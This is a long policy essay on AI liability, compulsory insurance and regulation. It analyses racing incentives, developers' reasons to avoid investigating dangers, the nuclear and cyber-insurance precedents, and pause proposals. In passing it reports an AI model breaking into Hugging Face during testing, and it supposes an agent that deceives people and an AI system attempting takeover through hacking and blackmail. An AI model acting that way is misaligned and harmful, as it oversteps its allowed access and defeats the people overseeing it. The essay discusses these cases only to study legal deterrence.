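Suppose a developer has $10 billion. It can develop its next model carefully and earn $3 billion for certain, or it can race. Racing brings a 25 per cent chance of earning $12 billion and a 75 per cent chance of earning nothing, so the average is also $3 billion. But racing carries a separate 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion accident, which would bankrupt the company. The table shows the company's expected worth, in billions of dollars, if it faces a $15 billion claim for an earlier accident.

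| Legal position | Careful development | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Certain to lose the claim | 0 | 1.7 |
| 40 per cent chance of winning either way | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 40 per cent chance of winning if careful, 30 per cent if it races | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Without the claim, the company prefers to develop carefully. If it is certain to lose the claim, careful development leaves it bankrupt, so racing is its only chance of survival. Racing exposes the public to an extra $5 billion of expected harm.

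A negligence rule can reduce this danger, because the company may still persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. But in this example a 40 per cent chance of winning is not enough. The company would need about a 72 per cent chance to prefer careful development, unless racing also made the jury less sympathetic. Ramakrishnan also mentions this effect on the jury, which changes the company's decision in the bottom row.

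This argument is awkward for Hanson and Weil, whose proposed awards for near misses could far exceed a developer's assets. A $20 billion award against a company with $10 billion would encourage it to gamble soon after an accident had shown that its systems were dangerous. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of a government bailout would not necessarily help, because executives would still expect to lose money and status if their company failed.

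The argument assumes that the company can keep control of its money. Racing to build a more powerful model is expensive, and investors may refuse to fund a company that will soon owe $15 billion, or creditors may force it into bankruptcy first. Any large debt can create the same temptation to race. Still, AI developers have attracted huge investments on the hope of very large future profits, and a company in trouble could try to raise money the same way.

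### How Ramakrishnan's view changed

In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave tort law a secondary role. That September, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Ramakrishnan published the Wall Street Journal article *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*. He wanted to build on tort law, arguing that detailed regulation "may be premature" because people still understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

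In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan quotes that passage and writes that understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage, but that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could. Anthropic had delayed the public release of a model because of its hacking ability, and an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face.

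In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Dean Ball had already suggested that the main task of a frontier AI regulator might be to help governments and the public understand the risks. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to empower officials or independent private firms to check that they do. He would keep tort law as a backstop, because the industry might capture a regulator or know far more than the regulator does.

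The new capabilities explain why he no longer considers regulation premature. The argument about records doesn't depend on them and would have applied in 2024, when companies had the same reasons to avoid incriminating evidence. But the companies' ignorance does more harm as the models become more dangerous.

### Extra damages and personal liability

Ramakrishnan considers several ways a legislature could make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of dangers. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, had not taken reasonable steps to do so, or had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.

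These penalties apply only to developers that lose a lawsuit, and a developer that hides an accident is less likely to lose one. Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm, and the victims have an 80 per cent chance of winning if the company discloses it but only a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The company's expected cost is $80 million if it discloses the accident and $10 million, before any penalty, if it doesn't. The penalty would have to exceed $700 million to make disclosure cheaper. If hiding the accident reduced the victims' chance to 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $7.9 billion. The better a company is at hiding accidents, the larger the penalty has to be, and the more likely it is to exceed what the company can pay.

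A requirement to hire investigators would be easier to enforce, because a court can easily tell whether a company hired any. The court would find it harder to judge whether they were independent. A developer could choose a friendly firm, and a firm that wanted more work would have a reason not to look too hard.

Another option is to make officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not employed independent investigators. No director could pay for all the damage, but this weakens the incentive less than it does for a company choosing among safety programmes, because a director can avoid personal ruin by ordering an investigation at the company's expense. Even a small chance of ruin should be enough to make that attractive.

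But insurance could undermine this. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research finding only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (those who are not executives) had to pay out of their own pockets. A legislature would probably have to stop companies from covering these payments. Personal liability would also have little effect on directors who thought a catastrophe was impossible or expected one to leave nobody alive to sue.

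Ramakrishnan's last proposal would penalise a developer after a catastrophe for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. The developer's directors could also be personally liable. The proposal would spread good practices quickly, but it would not encourage anyone to look for a danger that the whole industry had missed.

He thinks these measures deserve consideration but doubts they could adequately offset the incentives liability creates. He is most doubtful about the most advanced systems, where investigation matters most and the harm could bankrupt the developer. The penalties would still be a form of liability, so they too would be weaker when a company expects to escape a lawsuit or cannot pay.

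### Duties to document

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about records, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers and makes meaningful oversight possible. Under a negligence standard, a developer is better able to prove that it took care if it can show how it tested a model, what it found and why it made each decision. Judges, lawyers and insurers told researchers that good records like these could significantly reduce a nuclear company's exposure to liability.

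Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards already have some legal force. In 1932, a US court found a tugboat's owner negligent for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might likewise expect an AI developer to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. That guidance recommends having a plan for halting systems that pose unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues think many developers may already be negligent because they appear to have no such plan.

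This answers part of Ramakrishnan's argument. Records of precautions help a developer, as do records of dangers it found and removed, but a record of a danger it found and could not remove could hurt it. A developer that keeps records voluntarily can document its precautions in detail and avoid the tests most likely to reveal dangers.

Kierans and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Researchers found that the industry's governance had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. To prevent this, the AI guidance would have developers document how they had dealt with safety problems and why they had accepted particular risks. Safety boards would have the power to stop development. Certified companies would have their liability capped,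 which would make documentation more attractive but weaken the threat of damages.

A law that only required developers to disclose what they knew could discourage them from looking for dangers. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that companies acquire less information about their products when they must disclose it, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad results. This holds both when companies are not liable at all and when they are liable for negligence. A documentation law would therefore have to specify which tests developers must run, as well as which results they must publish.

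Courts could support such a law by penalising missing evidence. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the provider proved otherwise. Ramakrishnan suggests a related rule for models that malfunction blatantly, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone, or the developer might have to prove that it had been careful. He proposes this mainly to make such cases easier for victims, but it would also make missing records less useful to the developer.

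Kierans and colleagues accept that tort law cannot prevent every harm and needs regulation to complement it. A rule that developers must run certain tests and keep the results is an ex ante rule, so fixing liability this way would provide much of what Ramakrishnan wants.

### What a defender of strict liability can answer

A defender of strict liability can say that much of Ramakrishnan's argument applies only to negligence. Under strict liability a company pays for an accident whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains nothing from ignorance unless the missing evidence helps it win the case. In several of the best-known AI cases there was little doubt about whose model was involved. Polinsky and Shavell also found that companies under strict liability do not care whether they reveal a product's risks, because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to avoid a risky product.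 A duty to disclose therefore does not reduce how much companies learn about those risks. That reasoning fails for harms too large for the company to pay for.

Weil's point about undiscovered safety methods applies to testing too, since a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for dangers that no official has listed. Regulation can also discourage investigation. A company applying for a licence has a reason not to find anything that would lead to a refusal, and the operators at Fukushima overlooked dangers even in a regulated industry. Ramakrishnan proposes giving the power to investigate to someone other than the developer. This would work only if the investigators had enough expertise and a legal right to examine the models, so that they didn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

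A defender of liability can also point to the developers' conduct. Much of the evidence that changed Ramakrishnan's mind came from the companies, which published it although injured people could already sue them for negligence. Ramakrishnan suggests that exposure to tort liability may be part of why much of the industry takes some risks seriously. So the threat of lawsuits has not stopped all investigation, though outsiders cannot tell which tests the companies decided not to run.

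These answers work best for strict liability that is limited to compensation. Weil's plan also includes insurance, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that insurance can make ignorance attractive under either rule, even when information is free. Suppose a company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is pays a premium of $50 million. If it investigated, it would learn to take better care and its average total cost would fall to $47 million, but the actual cost would be either $7 million or $87 million, with equal probability. A cautious company might prefer to pay a fixed $50 million. The effect depends on how much the company dislikes risk, so it may be small for a large developer.

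The punitive damages in Weil's plan create a bigger problem, because they depend on the risk that the company knew or should have known about. Internal tests would be the best evidence of that risk. A company that had never run them could still owe damages for what it should have known, but the victims' experts would have much less evidence to use.

Hanson's formula has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of harm, and complete logs would show that it had deceived people and that its values had changed greatly. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, those two conditions bring the damages to $99 million. If the developer had kept no logs, the victims might be able to prove only negligent monitoring, and the developer would owe $33 million. A legislature could remove the advantage of not keeping logs by counting as met every condition that the missing logs might have revealed.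 In practice, this would force developers to keep logs before anything went wrong.

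## Compulsory insurance, and when it amounts to a licence or a ban

Hanson, Weil and McCluskey would all require AI developers to carry insurance, partly to solve the judgment-proof problem. But the requirement can also constrain developers before anyone is hurt. A developer that no insurer will cover may be unable to release its model, and an insurer that does offer cover can set terms. Weil admits that this makes his plan "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. How close it comes to regulation depends on how insurers respond to requests for cover.

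### From application to refusal

Suppose the developer in the opening example, whose model would earn $400 million, must show that it has $100 billion of cover before release. The developer applies to an insurer, which examines the model or hires specialists to do so. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) lists what an insurer could look at before any accident: the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the company plans to deploy the model.

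If the insurer charged only what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $200 million, provided the developer had done the safety work. But insurers add a margin when they can't estimate a risk well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) draws on conversations with insurers to estimate that a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the amount insured, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber insurance. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps to provide AI cover.) At 6 per cent, $100 billion of cover would cost $6 billion, thirty times the expected harm. That would block even a model that earned $2 billion, although the safety work and the remaining expected harm would together cost only $500 million.

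Weil regards the extra charge as a tax on systems that are hard to evaluate, one that developers could reduce by being more open. He thinks the insurance requirement is working if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium.

The policy would also impose conditions, which might include stronger containment during testing, better protection against theft of the model, or closer monitoring of AI agents. The insurer could make the developer pay the first part of any loss, and refuse claims if the developer broke the terms. Weil expects yearly policies that cover everything a developer does. A major new training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, or abilities beyond those already tested would trigger a new assessment. This is broader than his 2024 plan, which applied when a company deployed a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face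 during testing, so a requirement that began at deployment would have come too late.

Compulsory insurance depends on the developer being liable, because an insurer that expects its client to owe nothing has no risk to charge for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report suggested that insurance could work without liability.

If every insurer refuses, the developer can deploy the model under Weil's plan only by raising enough capital to insure itself.

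### Insurers as licensing authorities

The same legal requirement can therefore have very different effects.

| What insurers do | If developers may insure themselves | If they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Sell cover for about the expected harm | Developers pay for their risks in advance | Developers pay for their risks in advance |
| Sell cover only on conditions | A private licence for developers without enough capital | A private licence for every developer |
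| Refuse | A ban on all but the richest developers | A ban on every developer |

Weil supports the option in the middle row. His 2026 essay responds to proposals for *independent verification organisations*, private firms that the government would license to check AI developers. Developers would usually choose and pay these firms, which Weil compares to the credit-rating agencies that gave risky securities good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A developer would also choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims.

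He argues that the government could supervise this system without expertise in AI, by setting the minimum cover for different circumstances and checking that insurers were solvent. Checking solvency is routine, but setting the minimum is harder than he suggests, because officials who require $100 billion of cover for one model and $1 billion for another have to judge how much damage each could do.

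An insurer can also be judgment-proof. If an insurer with $5 billion of capital wrote the $100 billion policy, a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster would give it an expected loss of $10 million, not $200 million, because it could lose only its capital. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require cover only for harms that private capital can pay for. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Public officials would oversee the risks that premiums leave out, so they would need the expertise that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

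CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, adds the democratic objection that voters can't remove insurers, and that insurers don't have to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. The report still favours using insurance to regulate AI, because legislation on new technologies has often failed or arrived too late.

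### When nobody will sell the policy

Governments have already used an insurance requirement as a ban. Almost all major oil ports turn away tankers without insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports plummeted, as CSIS recounts.

An insurance requirement for AI could have the same effect unintentionally. Trout expects most insurers to refuse to cover AI catastrophes much beyond $500 million. The most cover that any company can buy for any kind of risk is about $20 billion, twice the figure Weil gives. A requirement of $100 billion would therefore stop every developer that couldn't insure itself. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they might comply through a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.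 They would then carry on much as before, because a captive puts no outsider's money at risk and so wouldn't provide the more cautious decision-maker that Weil wants.

Trout would bar captive insurers and require only a few leading developers to carry insurance, with cover of around $2 billion or more for a short list of catastrophes. Insurers would probably still refuse, and Trout considers a complete halt for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover jointly if the developers don't.

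In the opening example, the premium on a $2 billion policy would by itself give the developer little reason to do the safety work, which costs $300 million but would cut the insurer's expected payout by only $16 million. Most of the pressure would have to come from the insurer's conditions and from the developer's own liability above $2 billion.

Trout expects the new insurer to be a monopoly. Developers could then no longer look for the insurer least worried about their models, but a single private body would decide who could build frontier AI. If that body were a mutual, the developers would own it. Trout thinks they would watch one another closely because they would share the losses. They might also agree on easy terms for themselves and harsh ones for newcomers.

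### McCluskey's forecast

In 2023 McCluskey tried to predict what would happen if the most ambitious labs had to hold $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance cover. This requirement would need an international agreement, because some countries would otherwise let dubious insurers sell policies that would never pay out much.

McCluskey also suggested a penalty of $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, for an AI system that made a serious attempt to take over the world. In McCluskey's example, the system uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, but people shut it down before it clearly harms anyone innocent. Ordinary damages would be small or zero, so the penalty would go well beyond tort law.

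McCluskey guessed that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because some accidents would do more damage than any company could pay for. But McCluskey saw little need for more financial reasons to avoid extinction, and didn't expect a lab like DeepMind to train a system that it thought had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. McCluskey worried more about a less responsible lab that was overconfident but would still respond to the cost of medium-sized accidents. If McCluskey thought that lab's system had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, its insurer might instead see a 5 per cent chance of a minor war. The premium to cover that risk might be enough to stop the project.

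The forecast has five scenarios, all of which assume that governments have agreed to impose strict liability for accidents resembling foom.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell policies, expected damages keep rising, and nobody can evade the rules |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Labs postpone risky training of large systems, but some start-ups avoid the requirement |
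| The hoped-for outcome | 10% | Advanced AI arrives a year or two later, and labs do more safety research |
| Oligopoly | 10% | A handful of companies buy cover for perhaps $10 billion each and change little else |
| No effect | 20% | Companies insure themselves or accept the cost, or small companies compete without cover |

On these figures, there is a 60 per cent chance that the requirement works as some kind of ban. McCluskey thought developers would probably find ways around it because lawmakers would struggle to define which research needed insurance. Uber and Airbnb grew by running businesses that didn't meet the legal definitions of taxis and hotels, and AI start-ups could do something similar. A ban that some developers evaded might give safety researchers one to five more years, but developers who were more reckless might then build the first very powerful systems. McCluskey couldn't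 say whether the world would be safer overall.

In the outcome McCluskey hopes for, insurers at first want more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable labs. A year later one policy sells for $5 billion, and six months after that several sell for $3 billion. These prices are very high. For a policy that covers $100 billion, a price of $3 billion equals the expected payout only if the chance of a total loss is 3 per cent. Nobody would pay more than $10 billion for $10 billion of cover, so the scenario makes sense only near the top of McCluskey's range of coverage amounts.

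McCluskey put the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5 per cent, but thought that was a lot given how dangerous the situation looked. The figure is lower than the 10 per cent for the hoped-for outcome, which may be because governments might never reach an agreement.

McCluskey still preferred this to any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt, partly because insurers and labs would study the risks more carefully than politicians. McCluskey also thought liability was less likely than a ban to protect established companies, suppress a good technology permanently or get caught up in the culture wars, and only a little harder to implement. Another advantage, shown by the falling premiums in the hoped-for outcome, is that the restriction eases as insurers become convinced that a lab is safe, without a political decision to lift it. The forecast includes one scenario that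 protects established companies and another that stops the technology for good, but McCluskey gave them a combined probability of only 15 per cent.

### How insurers have treated AI since 2025

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risk. The organisation that writes standard policy language for American insurers published clauses excluding generative AI, and its exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, according to CSIS. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply the exclusions.

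Some of the wording is very broad, such as W.R. Berkley's proposal to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That would spare the insurer having to prove that AI was involved, which can be difficult after a cyberattack, as Josephine Wolff of Tufts University explains in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026). In August, Jergler (2026) wrote in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers hadn't checked their cover, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

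These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but the developers are short of cover too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 3 per cent of McCluskey's minimum. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and its insurance did not pay the full amount. Anthropic's IPO prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Both companies have reportedly considered captives.

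Insurers can cover house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down at once. But thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright. The problems included the size of the largest possible loss and the fact that customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI.

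Some companies do sell AI cover. The insurer CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. But such policies cover only $25 million to $50 million per customer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes *catastrophe bonds* for larger harms. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

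Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They note that many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and predict that AI-specific cover will grow as cyber insurance did.

CSIS considers the retreat a serious threat to the use of AI, because many businesses can't do anything they can't insure. That is true where a law or a customer insists on cover, as oil ports do. Frontier developers have faced no such requirement and have kept building more powerful models with little insurance against catastrophe. If Congress had required $10 billion of cover in late 2026, OpenAI would have had to either stop or find nearly all of it from its own funds or investors.

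### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the operators could afford, so a requirement to insure against the worst accident would have kept reactors from being built. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to the cap, leaving the public to bear the risk of any greater harm.

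Weil argued in 2024 that the cap on nuclear liability was the wrong model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because companies then don't have to pay for the largest risks they create. The nuclear cap also came with strict safety regulation. Weil thinks this regulation almost entirely stifled the industry, but he accepts that officials at least knew how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

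Trout would make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, let victims sue only the developer, and cap the liability. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little harm, because beyond some level, larger damages wouldn't make developers or insurers take more care.

The opening example supports only part of this. With a cap of $10 billion, the safety work would reduce the expected payout by $80 million, so the developer wouldn't spend $300 million on it. With a cap of $40 billion, the work would save $320 million, so the developer would do it, as it would with no cap. But it would then release the model, which earns $400 million, because its total cost would be $380 million. Without a cap, the total cost would be $500 million and the developer would hold the model back. A high cap can therefore preserve the incentive to take care and still allow a release that does more harm than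 good.

The nuclear case shows that insurers can inspect a dangerous technology seriously. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspections find. However, a federal agency also oversees the plants, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety is due to the insurer. CSIS adds that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places. A developer can run copies of an AI model in many data centres, and once it publishes the model, anyone can run it.

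Weil now sees one part of the Act as a model for shared residual liability. After an accident at any American reactor, the Act can require the operators of all the others to contribute to the damages. If five AI developers could each pay $20 billion, a similar rule would make $100 billion available to pay a judgment against any of them. He also suggests that the government could share the cost of still larger harms, as it does with terrorism insurance. That protection would weaken developers' incentives in the way he objected to in 2024, unless the government charged them for it according to their risk.

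### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers that are willing to sell cover may still not make their customers safer. Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, draw their case against relying on AI liability from the history of cyber insurance.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and companies hoped that insurers would use their claims records to find out which protections worked, and offer discounts to customers that adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, much faster than the government could change its rules. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that it did little to improve security.

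Insurers lacked data because companies didn't have to report most attacks, and hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers didn't expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also struggled to judge how secure each customer was. Most relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not that it did so badly. They therefore usually based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security often got no discount.

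Insurers could also reduce claims more cheaply by helping customers defend themselves in court. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyers insurers provided after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which protections had been in place, because victims might use the information. This also deprived insurers of evidence about which protections worked. Ramakrishnan fears that AI developers, too, will avoid keeping records that victims might use against them.

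Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to be at least as bad for AI. They conclude that only ex ante rules are likely to change how companies protect their models, starting with requirements to report harms and carry out tests and audits.

Abraham and Sharkey's prediction doesn't really answer this. They point out that cyber insurance has become a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that the market grew, but complain that computer systems didn't become much safer as a result.

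Trout replies that even if insurers can't set an accurate price for each company, they can refuse to cover companies that lack particular protections. A crude premium, such as one based on the scale of a developer's operations, can also help. It gives the developer no reason to make a model safer, but it discourages deploying the model too widely or too soon.

Compulsory cover for frontier AI would also have fewer customers than cyber insurance. An insurer won't spend $2 million inspecting a company that pays a $20,000 premium, but it might well for one that pays $200 million. Cyber insurers avoided intrusive checks partly because customers could go to a competitor, which a developer couldn't do if there were only one approved insurer. But the insurer wouldn't learn from better inspections which precautions prevent an AI catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators would have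 the same difficulty.

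## What advocates of a pause or ban say about liability

Some AI safety advocates want governments to halt AI development, at least for a time. An insurance requirement could also halt it, even if nobody intended that. Several of the best-known advocates of a halt also want developers to pay for the harm they cause, and object only to relying on liability to prevent a catastrophe.

### Liability in the 2023 pause letter

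In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that more than 30,000 people had signed within a year.

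McCluskey read Hanson's plan as partly a response to calls for a pause, but the people who signed the pause letter had also asked for liability. They wanted developers to work with policymakers during the pause on measures that included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits and "liability for AI-caused harm". They didn't say whether the liability should be strict or who should insure it.

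The signatories also wanted safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a test that differs from any liability rule. Under strict liability, a company can release a dangerous model if the model earns enough to cover the expected damages. In the opening example, the model still had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage after the safety work. If it earned $2 billion, the company could release it under strict liability, but an auditor applying the letter's test would consider only the danger.

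Later in 2023 the Future of Life Institute supported the EU's proposed liability directive. In *FLI AI Liability Directive*, it argued that liability could make harm less likely before a product reached the market. It therefore supported liability as a way to prevent harm, as Hanson and Weil do, but as one measure among several.

### Yudkowsky's condition

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in a single sentence, which Hanson added to his post on Overcoming Bias: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." This is a concession from someone who wants AI development stopped, but it depends on worldwide enforcement.

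Suppose two countries each have one leading lab, and only the first country makes developers pay for near misses. Its lab works on safety for an extra year in response. That lab still finishes first if the foreign lab is two years behind, but not if the gap is six months. This matters less for ordinary harms, because the first country still gets safer products from its own lab. But if one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, it doesn't matter which country built it.

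Worldwide enforcement would require courts in every country with an advanced lab to order that lab to pay far more than its victims had lost, even when the victims were foreigners and the government regarded the lab as a national asset. A court in another country could make the lab pay only if the lab had property that the court could seize. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible.

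Cheating would also be hard to prove. A government could sign the treaty and let its courts award only small sums. Other governments would struggle to tell bad faith from ordinary caution from a few cases. McCluskey preferred compulsory insurance to any likely pause, but thought an international agreement on insurance would face difficulties that a direct ban would not. McCluskey also feared that China would see any American-led restriction, including liability, as an attempt to exclude it from AI, and would then be under more pressure to blockade Taiwan.

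Governments that could meet Yudkowsky's condition would therefore have done much of the diplomacy needed for a ban. He said only that the scheme might help, not that it would be enough.

### The incentive to race

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. When members of a Canadian parliamentary committee asked him about liability, he said the subject was slightly outside his field, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called liability a useful tool and thought it made sense for developers to bear some of it, but he said it would not "solve the incentives for racing for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

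He also doubted that governments could handle general-purpose AI with separate liability rules for each industry. The same model might help a chemist discover a drug, a hacker find flaws in software, and someone else make a dangerous compound. A rule written for medical products would cover only the first use. This is an argument for placing liability on whoever builds the general model, as Weil's plan does.

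A simple model shows why damages might fail to stop a race. Suppose two labs are competing to build the first superintelligent system, which would be worth $1 trillion to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each lab can be careful or race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one races, it has a 90 per cent chance. Racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe with survivors who could sue. The table shows what a lab expects to gain, in billions of dollars, ignoring the assets it already has and any effect of its rival's accidents.

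| The lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 | 100 |
| Races, with no liability | 900 | 500 |
| Races, and would lose everything after a catastrophe | 810 | 450 |
| Races, and would have to pay for a catastrophe in full | 400 | 0 |

Without liability, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although they would do just as well, and the public would be much safer, if both were careful. The threat of bankruptcy barely changes this. The chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 44 per cent before a lab preferred to be careful when its rival was careful, and 80 per cent when its rival was racing.

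In the bottom row, liability stops the race because each lab does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. So damages can outweigh even a very large prize if the developer has to pay them. But nobody can pay $5 trillion, and Trout puts the most insurance any company can buy at about $20 billion. Weil would collect the money through awards for near misses, but a lab would still have to be able to pay $500 billion, the expected harm from racing, before the catastrophe happened. The racing objection is therefore a version of the judgment-proof problem, made worse by the size of the prize and the presence of a rival.

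The model also assumes that both labs know the risk. A lab that put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would race even if it had to pay for all the damage, because its expected liability would be only $5 million. This is the winner's curse again, and Weil's insurance requirement could not correct it here, because no insurer would cover damage that large.

### Aguirre's limit on computing power

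Aguirre has worked out in detail how liability and a ban could work together. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a legal limit on the computation that goes into an AI system and strict liability for the most dangerous systems under that limit.

The limit would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second while the system runs. Developers would have to report any model above a hundredth of either figure. Aguirre admits that computation is an imperfect measure of danger, but officials can count it, and only a few companies make or operate large numbers of the specialised chips. The chips could also enforce the rules by working only in an approved location, connecting only to approved chips, or stopping after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed their permission.

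Below the limit, strict liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacked one of these would normally face only fault-based liability, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions, which is not autonomous. Developers could also avoid strict liability by using much less computation than the limit allowed, or by making a convincing case that they could control the system. This would give them a reason to build safer kinds of AI as well as to take more care with dangerous ones.

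Aguirre hopes that companies facing strict liability would not build the most dangerous systems until they could make them trustworthy, partly because their own leaders would be at risk. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* specifies personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. This addresses the judgment-proof problem differently from Weil's insurance requirement, because insurance can cover a director's damages but not a prison sentence. However, a director who sincerely believed that a system was safe, and had some evidence for it, would probably not have been grossly negligent, so the threat would work best on people who already knew they were taking a serious risk.

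Aguirre wants legislation to set out when courts could halt the training or use of a system that endangered the public, if the threat of damages and prison failed to deter its developer. Courts could act before harm occurred, and their power to do so wouldn't depend on the company's assets or its expectations about liability.

He would start with liability because a legislature could clarify it immediately, without writing detailed technical standards, whereas regulation takes years. But he writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks from a new technology. In the long run he wants a licensing agency whose requirements rise with a model's capabilities, up to numerical guarantees of safety before development begins. Developers that complied with these rules would then return to fault-based liability.

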